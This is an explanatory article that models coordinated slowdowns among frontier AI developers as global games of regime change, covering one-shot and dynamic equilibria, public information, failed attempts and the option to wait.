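# Dynamic global games and the timing of coordinated AI slowdowns

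## What is a global game, and how can a coordinated AI slowdown be described as one?

A global game is a model of coordination under uncertainty in which several players choose at the same time. Each player does better by matching the others, but has only its own slightly inaccurate reading of how favourable the situation is. With perfect shared knowledge, the players could often settle on either of two outcomes, but a little private uncertainty frequently leaves only one. The idea comes from van Damme and Carlsson's *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), and economists have since used it to study currency crises, bank runs, debt defaults and coups.

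The developers of the most capable AI systems face roughly this kind of choice. Their models now do part of the research that produces the next models, and each company has its own measurements of how much that speeds up its work. These and published measurements make up the acceleration evidence, meaning observations that bear on whether AI progress is speeding up because AI does AI research. If the evidence grows strong, the companies may want to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that the heads of several American AI firms backed a call to do so in September 2026. But the evidence comes in stages, each company sees a different part of it, and a company that slows alone may only fall behind its competitors. Global games can at least make precise the question of whether developers in this position would act together, and whether they would do it in time.

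### Two developers with full knowledge

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" to the question of whether he would support a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, and added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh take the exchange as a sign that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

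Suppose two developers have these preferences. Each developer that slows down loses c, a number between 0 and 1 that represents lost revenue and position. A joint slowdown is worth 1 to each developer, and a lone slowdown is worth nothing.

| A developer's payoff | The other slows | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| It slows | 1 − c | −c |
| It continues | 0 | 0 |

Suppose c is 0.4. A developer gains 0.6 by slowing if its rival also slows, but loses 0.4 if its rival continues, so it slows if it expects its rival to slow and continues if it expects its rival to continue. Both slowing and both continuing are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither developer would gain by changing its own choice alone. Both developers prefer the equilibrium in which they slow, because each gets 0.6 instead of 0. But each equilibrium confirms the expectations that lead to it, so we can't use the payoffs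 to predict which one will occur.

The developers in this example lack no information. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, a survey of the field, trace the two equilibria to the players having too much information. The simple model assumes that the facts are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on) and that each player is certain of what the other will do in equilibrium. Beliefs can then line up perfectly around either outcome.

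### What a private signal changes

Van Damme and Carlsson's example of two investors can also describe two developers deciding whether to slow down. Let v be the value of slowing down. A developer that slows gets v if the other also slows and v − 1 if it does not. A developer that continues gets 0. When v is above 1, slowing is best whatever the other does. When v is below 0, continuing is best whatever the other does. When v is between 0 and 1, there is one equilibrium in which both slow and another in which both continue.

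Now the developers no longer observe v directly. Each sees only a private signal, equal to v plus its own normally distributed error, and before the signals arrive every value of v is equally likely. Each developer's best estimate of v is then its own signal, and each considers the rival's signal equally likely to be above or below its own.

The rest of the argument rules out losing choices step by step. Suppose the signal errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. A developer with a signal below 0 continues, whatever it believes about its rival. Both developers can work this out, so a developer with a signal of exactly 0 puts at least a one-half chance on its rival continuing. Its expected payoff from slowing is then at most −0.5, so it continues too. The same reasoning rules out slowing for every signal up to about 0.15. Once neither developer slows below 0.15, slowing is also a losing choice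 up to about 0.25, then 0.31, then 0.36, and the boundary gradually approaches 0.5. A mirror-image argument starts from signals above 1, where slowing is always best, and works down through 0.85 and 0.75 to the same point. The only strategy left is a threshold strategy, in which a developer slows down exactly when its own signal passes a cutoff of 0.5.

The argument requires only that extreme cases, in which one choice is plainly best, are possible. It needs no assumptions about the rival's mood or reputation, and it works however small the errors are. Van Damme and Carlsson proved the general version for games with two players and two choices each, showing that players end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink toward zero. In a symmetric game like this one, that means each player makes the choice that does best if the other is equally likely to choose either option.

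### The one-shot regime change game

Applied work mostly uses a version with many players, the regime change game, in which a status quo falls if enough players act against it. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) sets out the one-shot form before extending it over time. In the AI case, the status quo is the race, and developers act against it by slowing down. The race's resistance, θ, is the share of frontier developers that must slow down at the same time for a joint slowdown to take hold.

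A is the share of developers that slow, and the slowdown succeeds if A is at least θ. A developer that slows gets 1 − c if the slowdown succeeds and −c if it fails. Continuing gives 0. A developer that puts probability p on success expects p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c from slowing, which simplifies to p − c, so it slows when p is at least c.

If everybody knew θ, there would again be a wide middle range with two equilibria, one in which everyone slows and one in which no one does. Below that range, at θ of 0 or less, the race gives way without any pressure, and above it, at θ greater than 1, no slowdown can stop the race. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, studied speculators deciding whether to sell a pegged currency, and described currencies in the corresponding middle range as "ripe for attack". By their account, Europe's exchange-rate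 system had been ripe for at least two years before the crises of the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps one. Models with two equilibria could not explain why the attacks came when they did.

Private signals close the gap here as well. Each developer sees x, which is θ plus a normal error. The precision of a signal is one divided by its variance, and β is the precision of these private signals, so the error has a standard deviation of 1/√β. A low x is good news for a slowdown. Suppose every developer slows when its signal is at or below some cutoff x\*. At a given θ, the share slowing is the share of signals below the cutoff:

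A(θ) = Φ(√β (x\* − θ))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number. This share shrinks as θ rises, while the share required grows. They cross once, at a critical resistance θ\*:

θ\* = Φ(√β (x\* − θ\*))  (1)

A slowdown takes hold whenever θ is at or below θ\*. The cutoff must also leave a developer that sits exactly on it indifferent, so that developer must put probability c on success. If the developers' shared prior belief about θ is nearly uninformative, a developer with signal x\* believes that θ is normally distributed around x\* with precision β. Indifference then means

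Φ(√β (θ\* − x\*)) = c  (2)

The normal curve is symmetric, so equation (2) can equally be written Φ(√β (x\* − θ\*)) = 1 − c. The left side is now the same as the right side of equation (1). Hence

θ\* = 1 − c

With c = 0.4, the critical resistance is 0.6, regardless of the amount of noise. Noise affects only the signal cutoff, which is about 0.625 when errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true θ is 0.5, roughly 89% of developers get signals below that cutoff and slow down, which is more than enough for the attempt to succeed. If θ is 0.65, only about 40% slow down, so the attempt fails and each developer that joined loses 0.4.

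A shortcut that Morris and Shin's survey names after Laplace gives the same answer. A developer exactly at the cutoff has no idea how its signal ranks against the others', so it should treat every share of other developers slowing, from none to all, as equally likely. The chance that this share reaches θ is then 1 − θ, and setting that equal to c gives θ\* = 1 − c.

A unique outcome can still be a bad one. At any resistance between 0.6 and 1, every developer would gain 0.6 if all of them slowed. They don't slow because they are too uncertain about what the others will do, even when they all have excellent information about θ itself.

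### How shared information undoes the result

The derivation leaned on a nearly uninformative prior. Developers also have information in common, from published benchmarks to reported incidents, and a public signal is information that all of them see and know the others see. Let this common belief about θ be normal with precision α. Angeletos and colleagues show that the one-shot game has a unique equilibrium, whatever the mean of the common belief, if and only if

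β ≥ α²/2π

The standard deviation of the private errors can be at most about 2.5 times the square of the common belief's standard deviation, so the condition becomes much stricter as the common belief narrows. When the common belief's standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the limit for the private errors falls from 0.63 to 0.025.

The reason is that sharp common information lets a developer at the cutoff judge where its signal stands in the group, which it cannot do when common information is vague. If everybody believes that θ is close to 0.5, a developer whose own signal is 0.7 will suppose that most others saw something lower, and it can predict fairly confidently what they will do under any rule. If the prevailing rule is to slow on almost any signal, it expects nearly everyone to slow and does the same. If the rule is to continue on almost any signal, it expects nearly everyone to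 continue and does so too. Developers therefore have reason to follow either rule if they expect the others to follow it, much as they did under full knowledge.

With c = 0.4, a common belief centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and private errors of the same size, the equilibrium equations have three solutions for θ\*, almost at 0, at about 0.45 and almost at 1. If the private errors shrink to 0.02, only one solution remains, at about 0.81. That is well above the 0.6 that θ\* approaches as private signals become still more exact, even though each developer's own signal is already five times as exact as the common belief. Each developer expects the shared view that resistance is only moderate to encourage the others, which gives it another reason to slow. Morris and Shin call this extra influence of public information the publicity multiplier, and they suggest it as one reason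 why financial markets seem to overreact to central bank announcements.

An analysis by the research organisation RAND suggests that incentives will favour faster development until developers and states can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the global risks. But in a regime change game, common knowledge that θ lies in the middle range makes both a joint slowdown and a self-confirming decision to keep racing possible throughout that range. Even where the uniqueness condition holds, Angeletos and colleagues show that multiple equilibria can return once players can act more than once.

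### Reading the symbols as AI

| Symbol | In the regime change game | In an AI slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| A | Share of players acting against the status quo | Share of frontier developers slowing at the same time |
| θ | Strength of the status quo | Resistance of the race |
| x | Private signal of θ | What a developer infers about θ from its own acceleration evidence |
| β | Precision of private signals | How closely those internal inferences track θ |
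| α | Precision of the common belief | How much published evidence settles for everyone at once |
| c | Cost of acting, relative to the stakes | Revenue and position at risk, relative to the value of a slowdown that holds |

The model depends most on the link between acceleration evidence and θ. A developer measures how much AI speeds up its research, not how many rivals would have to slow, so the link rests on an assumption about politics and business. The assumption is that strong acceleration evidence suggests a low θ, because governments, investors and rivals then accept a slowdown more readily, and a smaller group of developers is enough to sustain it.

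The assumption is reasonable but could be wrong. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that laboratories and policymakers feared handing the lead to China if the United States slowed alone. Both facts push θ up. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, warned in the same article that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. If evidence of acceleration increases that fear, it could raise θ, whereas the mapping assumes that such evidence lowers it.

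The evidence can also change c. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) adapts the one-shot game to coups d'état and separates the benefit b of a successful attempt from the loss k from a failed one, so that c is k/(b + k). A developer with c = 0.4 gains one and a half times as much from a slowdown that holds as it loses from one that fails. If new evidence of danger doubled that gain, c would fall to 0.25 and the critical resistance would rise from 0.6 to 0.75. Alarming evidence could therefore help a slowdown succeed even if θ stayed the same.

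### Where the fit is loose

The analysis so far assumes complementarity, meaning that each developer gains more from slowing when others slow. Many people doubt this assumption. The Axios headline describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by continuing whatever its rival does. Racing is then the only equilibrium, with or without private signals, so a global game isn't needed to select one.

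The regime change game leaves out the incentive to keep going while rivals slow, because it always gives continuing a payoff of 0. A developer that did this would presumably take the lead and also share in any added safety. If its payoff in that case is f, the critical resistance falls to 1 − c/(1 − f). With c = 0.4, an f of 0.2 lowers it from 0.6 to 0.5, and an f of 0.6 lowers it to 0, so developers would never slow unless the race was about to stop anyway. Strong evidence of acceleration may well raise f, since a lead is worth more when AI progress speeds up further progress.

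Models of AI races show what determines whether a slowdown has the structure of a global game, but they don't settle whether it does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies race for a prize, and a company that develops unsafely risks a setback that wipes out its winnings. If the companies can choose only between "always safe" and "always unsafe", mutual unsafe development is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk of a setback is at most 51.5%, and mutual safety is the only equilibrium when it is above 92.1%. Between those values both are equilibria, which is the structure a global game needs. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same two-player game and notes that unsafe development yields a higher payoff in every round, whatever the rival does, because the possible setback comes only later. A company that looks only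 at one quarter's results can therefore see a prisoner's dilemma where a company that looks at the whole race sees a coordination problem.

The middle zone sets a high bar if it begins only when unsafe development is more likely than not to ruin the company doing it, partly because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models N laboratories, each of which bears only one Nth of the hazard that its own speed adds. A laboratory that speeds up also lowers the others' odds of winning, so laboratories go faster than they would jointly choose. The balance may differ for states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause depending on the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence and the uncertainty of the technology. On balance,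 the statements of Hassabis and Amodei are evidence for complementarity, but weak evidence, because an executive loses nothing by saying that he would pause if everyone else did.

The number of players has a limited effect on the result. The regime change game has a continuum of players, none of whom can affect the outcome alone, whereas the AI frontier has a handful of companies. Suppose there are four of equal size, with c = 0.4 and very small errors. A developer at the cutoff thinks it equally likely that zero, one, two or three of the others will slow. If a slowdown needs three of the four, at least two others must join the developer. It puts the chance of that at one half, which is above c, so it slows. If a slowdown needs all four, the chance is one quarter, which is below c, so it continues. The critical resistance is 0.75, instead of 0.6 with a continuum, because each developer's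 own decision now counts towards the total.

Inequality among the players is a harder problem. Morris and Shin's survey describes a currency model with one large trader and many small ones, in which the outcome depends on how well informed the large trader is compared with the rest. Heinemann, in *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, summarizes this line of work as finding that a well-informed large trader makes a crisis more likely. By analogy, a leading developer with the best internal measurements could set off a slowdown that equally placed developers would never start. The number of firms can also matter. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a critical market size above which firms race towards artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has negative expected value for them.

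Real developers can also slow by degrees. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets each firm pick any speed from zero to one, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* lets each laboratory choose what share of its resources goes to research. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that, as the noise vanishes, there is still a unique outcome with any number of players and actions, provided that complementarity holds. With only two speeds and identical payoffs, the theory predicts the same outcome whatever the distribution of the small errors. With more speeds, the predicted outcome may depend on that distribution, which nobody knows for laboratories' private measurements.

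Economists developed dynamic global games to study currency crises, bank runs and investment. No dynamic global game with private signals written for AI developers appears to have been published by October 2026, so applying those results to an AI slowdown means arguing by analogy. Some related models do give AI competitors private information. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models one state trying to convince another that it would not abuse a decisive advantage, but only one side has private information. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* comes closer, because two laboratories each have a private warning system and each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. Warnings fail in that model because a rival may suspect that the evidence exaggerates the risk. Morris and Shin's survey describes a simpler version of the same problem.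 If a player benefits from the other's cooperation even when it does not plan to cooperate itself, it has a motive to overstate its signal, and the players can no longer reach the efficient outcome by simply telling each other what they saw. AI developers are in that position, since each gains when a rival slows down.

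## Why can several outcomes become possible again once developers learn over time?

In the one-shot game, developers get a single chance to slow down together. Real developers could try again later, with better measurements and the knowledge that their first attempt failed. Angeletos and colleagues add both kinds of information to the regime change game, and they attribute the return of multiple equilibria to the interaction between the two.

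### The game over many periods

The race has a fixed resistance θ, which nobody ever learns exactly. At the start, all developers believe that θ is normally distributed with mean z and precision α. In each period, every developer receives a new private signal of θ and then either slows or continues. If the share that slows is at least θ, the race and the game end. If not, all developers face the same choice in the next period.

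Each period has the payoffs of the one-shot game, so a developer that joins a failed attempt loses c even if a later attempt succeeds. Developers see only whether the race is still running, not who else slowed or how many did.

A developer can combine its private signals into one reading, xₜ, an average that gives more weight to more precise signals. The precision of the reading, βₜ, is the sum of the signals' precisions, so a signal with precision 1 followed by one with precision 3 gives a reading with precision 4 and a standard error of 0.5. Angeletos and colleagues assume that βₜ grows without limit and satisfies the one-shot condition for uniqueness, βₜ ≥ α²/2π, in every period. The game would therefore have one equilibrium if developers could act in only one period, whichever period that was, so any additional equilibria must come from repetition.

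Each developer is one of very many, so its own choice doesn't decide whether the race ends, and its past choices don't affect its later payoffs. It can treat every period as a one-shot game and slow down whenever it thinks the probability of success in that period is at least c. Only developers' beliefs about θ change from one period to the next.

### How to find each period's cutoff

Let θₜ\* be the critical resistance in period t, so that any race with resistance θ at or below θₜ\* has ended by the end of that period. If the race is still running when period t begins, it is common knowledge that θ is above θₜ₋₁\*.

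The first period is the one-shot game, which has a single solution, θ₁\*. Every later period has an equilibrium in which nobody slows. If the race is still going, its resistance must be above 0, so it won't end unless some developers slow. A developer that expects no one else to slow therefore expects its own slowdown to fail. In this equilibrium, the critical resistance stays the same as in the previous period.

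An attempt requires a cutoff xₜ\* such that developers slow when their readings are at or below it. Two conditions tie this cutoff to the critical resistance, and they parallel equations (1) and (2) of the one-shot game:

θₜ\* = Φ(√βₜ (xₜ\* − θₜ\*))  (3)

Pr(θ ≤ θₜ\* | xₜ\*, θ > θₜ₋₁\*) = c  (4)

Equation (3) is equation (1) with the precision of the current period. Equation (4) again makes the marginal developer, whose reading is exactly at the cutoff, indifferent, but this developer also knows that θ is above θₜ₋₁\*. Substituting (3) into (4) and writing out the normal distributions leaves one equation with one unknown:

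1 − Φ(a) / Φ(b) = c  (5)

where

a = [√βₜ Φ⁻¹(θₜ\*) + α(z − θₜ\*)] / √(βₜ + α)

b = a + √(βₜ + α) (θₜ\* − θₜ₋₁\*)

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The left side of equation (5) is the marginal developer's chance of success. Φ(b) is the probability that this developer would give to θ being above θₜ₋₁\* if it knew nothing about earlier attempts. In the first period there are no earlier attempts to learn from, so Φ(b) equals 1 and the equation is the one-shot condition.

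To find an equilibrium, one solves the first period for θ₁\* and puts it into equation (5) for the second. If the equation then has no solution, nobody slows in the second period and θ₂\* equals θ₁\*. If it has solutions, the equilibrium can use any one of them or have nobody slow. The same step then applies to the third period and so on. Angeletos and colleagues prove that this procedure yields every monotone equilibrium, meaning one in which a lower reading never makes a developer less likely to slow, and no others.

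The equation can have two solutions after a failed attempt because the marginal developer's chance of success then rises before it falls as the proposed critical resistance increases. In the one-shot game, with private signals precise enough for uniqueness, that chance falls steadily, so it equals c only once. After a failed attempt, the chance is zero if the proposed critical resistance is no higher than the last one, because developers know that any race that weak would already have been stopped. The chance is also close to zero when the proposed value is near 1, because the marginal developer's signal is then so high that it thinks the race is unstoppable. Between these two values, the chance may cross c twice or never reach it.

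### A worked example

Suppose that c is 0.4, the shared prior belief has precision 1 and a mean of about 1.18, and the first private signals also have precision 1. The developers initially think there is a 57% chance that θ is above 1, in which case no slowdown could succeed.

In the first period, the critical resistance is about 0.30, and developers slow when their signal is at or below −0.22. A developer with a signal of −0.22 gives it the same weight as the prior mean, so its best estimate of θ is 0.48, with a standard error of 0.71. The chance that θ is 0.30 or lower is therefore 40%, which equals c. If the true resistance is 0.5, only 23% of developers get signals low enough to slow, and the attempt fails.

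In the second period, a further signal raises the precision of each reading to 4. In the third, much better evidence raises it to 100 (a standard error of 0.1). The table gives the marginal developer's chance of success for several proposed values of the critical resistance, after a first attempt that failed at 0.30.

| Proposed critical resistance | Chance of success at precision 4 | Chance of success at precision 100 |
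|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

In the second period, at precision 4, the chance never gets above about 0.22. The marginal developer needs 0.4 to slow, so the only equilibrium is one in which nobody slows. In the third period, at precision 100, the chance equals 0.4 at two critical resistances, about 0.37 and 0.58. There are therefore three equilibria, one at each of these resistances and one in which nobody slows.

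If the true resistance is 0.5, about 83% of developers slow under the higher cutoff and the race ends, while about 5% slow under the lower cutoff and the race continues. In the third equilibrium, no developer slows, so the race also continues. Each developer's evidence is the same across the three equilibria, and in each one it makes the best choice given what it expects the others to do.

The equilibrium at 0.37 is fragile. If developers expected a slightly more generous rule, the marginal developer's chance of success would rise above 0.4 and even more developers would want to slow. A slightly stricter rule would push that chance below 0.4, and developers would drop out until the attempt collapsed. Angeletos and colleagues call the lower of the two solutions unstable and the higher one stable, so in practice the choice is between a large attempt and none.

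### Why survival discourages and new evidence revives

After a failed attempt, every developer knows that the race is not among the weakest. Without knowing of the first attempt, a developer with a reading of 0.5 at precision 4 would give a 23% chance to θ being 0.30 or lower. The failure rules out those cases, where a slowdown would have been easiest. The developer also knows that its rivals have learned the same thing, so it expects fewer of them to slow.

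At precision 100, a developer with the same reading would give only a 2% chance to such a low θ. Its own evidence already makes one unlikely, so it learns almost nothing new from the failure. Another attempt becomes possible because developers with better private evidence learn less from the failure. If developers received no private evidence after the first period, the only equilibrium would be one in which they try once and never again.

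Better evidence also makes developers rely less on their prior belief, which can raise or lower the critical resistance. The next table leaves out survival and shows the critical resistance if developers could act only once, at three levels of precision and for two priors.

| Precision of readings | Prior mean 1.18 | Prior mean 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

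Both columns approach 0.6, which is 1 − c, from opposite sides. The figures are also ceilings on the θ at which any later attempt can succeed, because knowing that the race has survived can only lower the marginal developer's chance of success. With a prior mean of 0.5, the first attempt ends every race with θ up to 0.72. If it fails, θ must be above 0.72, which is higher than the ceiling in every later period, so developers never try again. With a prior mean of 1.18, the first attempt ends only races with θ up to 0.30, so a second attempt could end races with θ between 0.30 and the later ceilings.

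Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2004), in *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change*, an earlier version of the same work, call the first kind of prior "aggressive" and the second "lenient". In the example, the threshold between them is a prior mean of about 0.705. At or below this threshold, there is only one monotone equilibrium, and developers make one attempt in it. Above it, there are infinitely many monotone equilibria, with at least one for any given number of attempts.

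When c is above one half, there are two intermediate cases. With c = 0.6 and the same precisions, a prior mean of up to about 0.25 gives a single equilibrium. Between about 0.25 and 0.30, a second attempt may be possible for a while, but attempts must stop after some date. Between about 0.30 and 0.40, a second attempt always becomes possible eventually, but it may reach so far that no third can follow. Above 0.40, no attempt can reach that far, so another eventually becomes possible after every failure.

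Doubt keeps later attempts possible, but that doesn't mean it helps a slowdown. Doubtful developers never end a race with a resistance above 0.6, however often they try. Hopeful developers give up for good after one failure, but their first attempt ends any race with a resistance up to 0.72.

### Quiet periods and unpredictable dates

After the first period, the model produces two kinds of phase. In what Angeletos and colleagues call phases of tranquility, no attempt can occur and developers only gather evidence. In phases of distress, an attempt may or may not occur, depending on what developers expect of one another. The resistance of the race is the same in both.

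The change from one phase to the other can be abrupt. In the example, no attempt is possible until the precision of readings reaches about 36 (a standard error of 0.17). At that point an equilibrium appears with a critical resistance of about 0.49. If the true resistance is 0.5, the share of developers who could slow in equilibrium jumps from zero to nearly half after a very small improvement in the evidence. An outsider who saw companies do nothing through a long run of improving measurements therefore couldn't infer that the next improvement would have no effect.

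How long a quiet phase lasts depends on how aggressive the last attempt was. If developers in the third period use the lower cutoff, 0.37, and fail, another attempt is possible at once, even with no new evidence, and its critical resistance could be about 0.46 or about 0.57. If they use the higher cutoff and fail at 0.58, no further attempt is possible until the precision reaches roughly 15,000, which is a standard error of about 0.008. Angeletos and colleagues prove that, in general, a quiet phase follows the most aggressive attempt possible in a period, and that it lasts longer when private evidence arrives more slowly.

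Fundamentals, here the race's resistance θ, can therefore be enough to predict whether the race survives but not when developers will try to stop it. In the example, a race with a resistance of 0.8 survives in every monotone equilibrium. From some date on, however, developers may try to stop it in any period, and an observer can't predict from θ in which periods they will. A race with a resistance of 0.30 or lower ends in the first period. Between 0.30 and 0.6, θ doesn't determine even the final outcome, because the race ends if developers at some point coordinate on a high enough cutoff and lasts forever if they don't.

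This is still a narrower set of outcomes than under full knowledge, where a race with any resistance between 0 and 1 could either end or continue. Private uncertainty still keeps races with resistance between 0.6 and 1 from ending. Multiple equilibria limit what a model can predict, but they don't make every outcome equally plausible. *Selection-Free Predictions in Global Games with Endogenous Information and Multiple Equilibria* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2012) makes a related point about a different game, in which a policymaker can take costly action to defend the status quo. Some predictions hold in all of that game's equilibria, including that the status quo is more likely to fall when the policymaker is weaker.

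### News, near misses and shocks

So far developers have learned only from private signals and from the survival of the race. Suppose they also receive public news about θ in every period, such as the findings of a government inquiry into how firms would respond to a slowdown. Angeletos and colleagues prove that with two or more periods there are then always several equilibria, whatever the prior mean or the precision of the signals. News that is bad enough for the race makes an attempt to slow down possible in any period, and after the first period it is always possible that nobody slows down.

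After a failed attempt, such news must be more alarming to make another attempt possible. For the same developers with readings of precision 16, no second attempt is possible without news. Suppose public reports raise the precision of their shared belief from 1 to 2. If the first attempt failed at 0.30, a second becomes possible once the reports lower the mean of that belief from 1.18 to about 0.41. If it failed at 0.45, the mean would have to fall to about −0.24. A report alarming enough to make a slowdown possible after a failure at 0.30 might therefore not be enough after a failure at 0.45.

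The assumption that nobody sees how many took part in a failed attempt fits AI badly, since a company that slowed down would probably announce it. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Supplement to "Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change"*, let players receive noisy signals of this number. The number is informative because more developers slow down when the race is weaker (lower θ). In the first period of the example, 23% of developers slow down if θ is 0.5, but only 13% do if it is 0.9. A failed attempt that many companies joined can therefore be encouraging, and a new attempt may become possible right after it without any other evidence. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan call this snowballing.

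If every developer saw the exact share that slowed, instead of a noisy signal of it, each could work out θ, and they would again be playing the game with full knowledge, which has two equilibria. AI developers may be closer to that case than currency speculators are, because there are only a handful of frontier companies and all of them can see who has slowed.

A race's resistance to a slowdown may also change over time. Angeletos and colleagues add a shock in each period, so that a slowdown takes hold if the share of developers slowing is at least θ + δωₜ, where ωₜ is random and δ scales the shocks. If everyone sees the shock before choosing, several equilibria remain, and a shock can start or end a quiet phase just as new evidence can. If the first attempt failed at 0.30 and a market crash then lowers the required share by more than 0.30, some of the surviving races would collapse without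 pressure, which could not happen after the first period without shocks. Developers with very low readings then slow regardless of what they expect others to do, so an attempt is certain to occur. Several equilibria also remain if developers learn the size of the shock only after choosing, because they can still work out how strong the race must have been to survive.

Shocks that nobody ever observes have a different effect, because they make survival weaker evidence about θ. The race may have survived the first attempt only because investors happened to be unusually firm that month, so developers can't completely rule out a θ below 0.30. In every period, some developers may have readings low enough that they would slow whatever the others did. With shocks of a given size, sufficiently precise private evidence then leaves a unique outcome in each period, for the same reason as in the one-shot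 game.

When the shocks are small, however, there is one equilibrium if readings in the second period are hardly better than in the first, several if they are moderately better, and one again if they are extremely precise. Angeletos and colleagues also show that as the shocks shrink, almost every equilibrium of the game without shocks has a close counterpart in the game with them over any fixed number of periods. Political and commercial support for an AI race surely shifts in ways that no company fully sees. Whether these shifts are enough to restore a unique outcome depends on their size relative to the errors in the companies' private readings, and nobody has measured either.

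The model is harder to analyze when resistance, θ, drifts, with each change building on the last. If developers receive private signals about a drifting θ, they can no longer summarize those signals in a single number, and the cutoff in each period depends on their whole history of signals. The paper avoids this problem by having each generation of players act once and leave. Several outcomes then remain possible if the drift is slow. AI companies stay in the game, so this version only approximates their situation.

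### A contrasting model in which one outcome survives

Repetition alone doesn't bring back multiple equilibria. *A theory of the onset of currency attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1999) studies a similar game in which the strength of the status quo follows a random walk. According to Angeletos and colleagues, the difference is that everyone learns the exact strength at the end of each period.

Once players know exactly how strong the status quo was, they learn nothing more from its survival. They start the next period with a shared belief centred on its last known strength and with private signals of how that strength has changed since. Each period is then a separate one-shot game with a unique equilibrium, and the strength of the status quo determines both whether it falls and when.

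The equivalent for AI would be a regular, trusted audit from which every developer learned exactly how many developers would have had to slow down for the last attempt to succeed. Such an audit seems unlikely, because that number depends on how governments, investors and rivals would have reacted to something that didn't happen. More plausibly, developers would know that an attempt had failed but disagree about how close it came to succeeding. In that respect, their position is closer to the game in which several equilibria return.

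### What the model implies for a second slowdown attempt

By analogy, the model suggests that a failed AI slowdown would make the next one harder for a time, even if the companies' reasons for wanting it had not changed. This requires an actual attempt, because if companies discuss slowing down and none does, they learn nothing from the race's survival about how hard it is to end.

Because the model holds θ fixed, it may understate or overstate the damage from a failure. A company that lost ground by slowing early might demand more partners the next time, but a failed attempt might also leave behind agreements and monitoring that make the next one easier. The model also treats the race as passive, whereas a government that had publicly defended the race through one attempt could acquire a reputation for doing so. Luo (2024), in *Reputation in Repeated Global Games of Regime Change with Exit*,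 studies repeated attempts to coordinate when reputation matters.

Better evidence then makes a new attempt possible but does not guarantee one. The possibility depends on how precisely the companies can infer θ, which better measurements of AI's effect on research may hardly improve. Even if their inferences become precise enough, equation (5) shows only that a new attempt would be self-confirming. Continuing to race would be too, so companies that waited for the evidence to settle the matter could wait indefinitely.

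A second attempt can also become possible if the cost of slowing falls, even if the evidence doesn't improve. In the example, the marginal developer's chance of success at precision 4 peaked at 0.22. If governments reduced c from 0.4 to 0.2 after the first failure, perhaps by compensating companies that slow, a second attempt would become possible straight away.

Those who want the race to continue could instead raise c, as a central bank raises interest rates to deter speculators. To rule out a second attempt in the example, c would have to stay above 0.22 at precision 4 and above about 0.48 at precision 100, and the required level approaches 0.7 as the evidence becomes exact. Angeletos and colleagues observe that a central bank's defence can also become more expensive as speculators learn, so the defence may only postpone a crisis.

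Postponing a slowdown does no damage in this model. A slowdown that takes hold in period 30 gives its participants the same payoff in that period as a slowdown in period 1 would have given them in period 1, and the race does no harm in the meantime. The model discounts later payoffs, but the discount factor does not appear in equation (5) because no single developer can make the race end sooner, as one of four large companies sometimes could.

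For AI, the missing cost may matter more than anything else in the model. If each period after the first adds 3 to the precision of developers' readings, a second attempt in the example becomes possible only in period 13. If the window in which a joint slowdown would still achieve its purpose closes in period 10, developers have only the first attempt. The proof that a new attempt eventually becomes possible assumes that the window never closes. Developers in the model also have no reason to save their effort for a better moment, because slowing in one period leaves them just as free to slow in the next.

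## Does the option to wait help or hinder coordination?

Suppose that, unlike in the repeated game, each developer can slow down only once and can't reverse the decision. Each developer then has a reason to wait, because it may learn, before risking anything, whether a slowdown will hold.

The option to wait can help or hinder a joint slowdown. A developer that would stay out if it had to decide today may join next month, once it knows more. But if most of its rivals wait for the same reason, too few developers may move early to start a slowdown. Economists have built models with both results. The models differ mainly in how much a developer loses by joining late, whether early and late slowdowns count toward the same total, whether late movers can see what early movers did, and how patient developers are.

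### A slowdown in two stages

Dasgupta (2007), in *Coordination and delay in global games*, adds a second stage to an otherwise standard global game. Applied to AI developers, the game runs as follows:

1. Each developer receives a private signal of the race's resistance, θ.
2. In the first stage, each developer either slows, which it can't undo, or waits.
3. Developers that waited receive much more accurate private information.
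4. In the second stage, they either slow or continue for good.
5. The slowdown holds if the share that slowed in the two stages together is at least θ.

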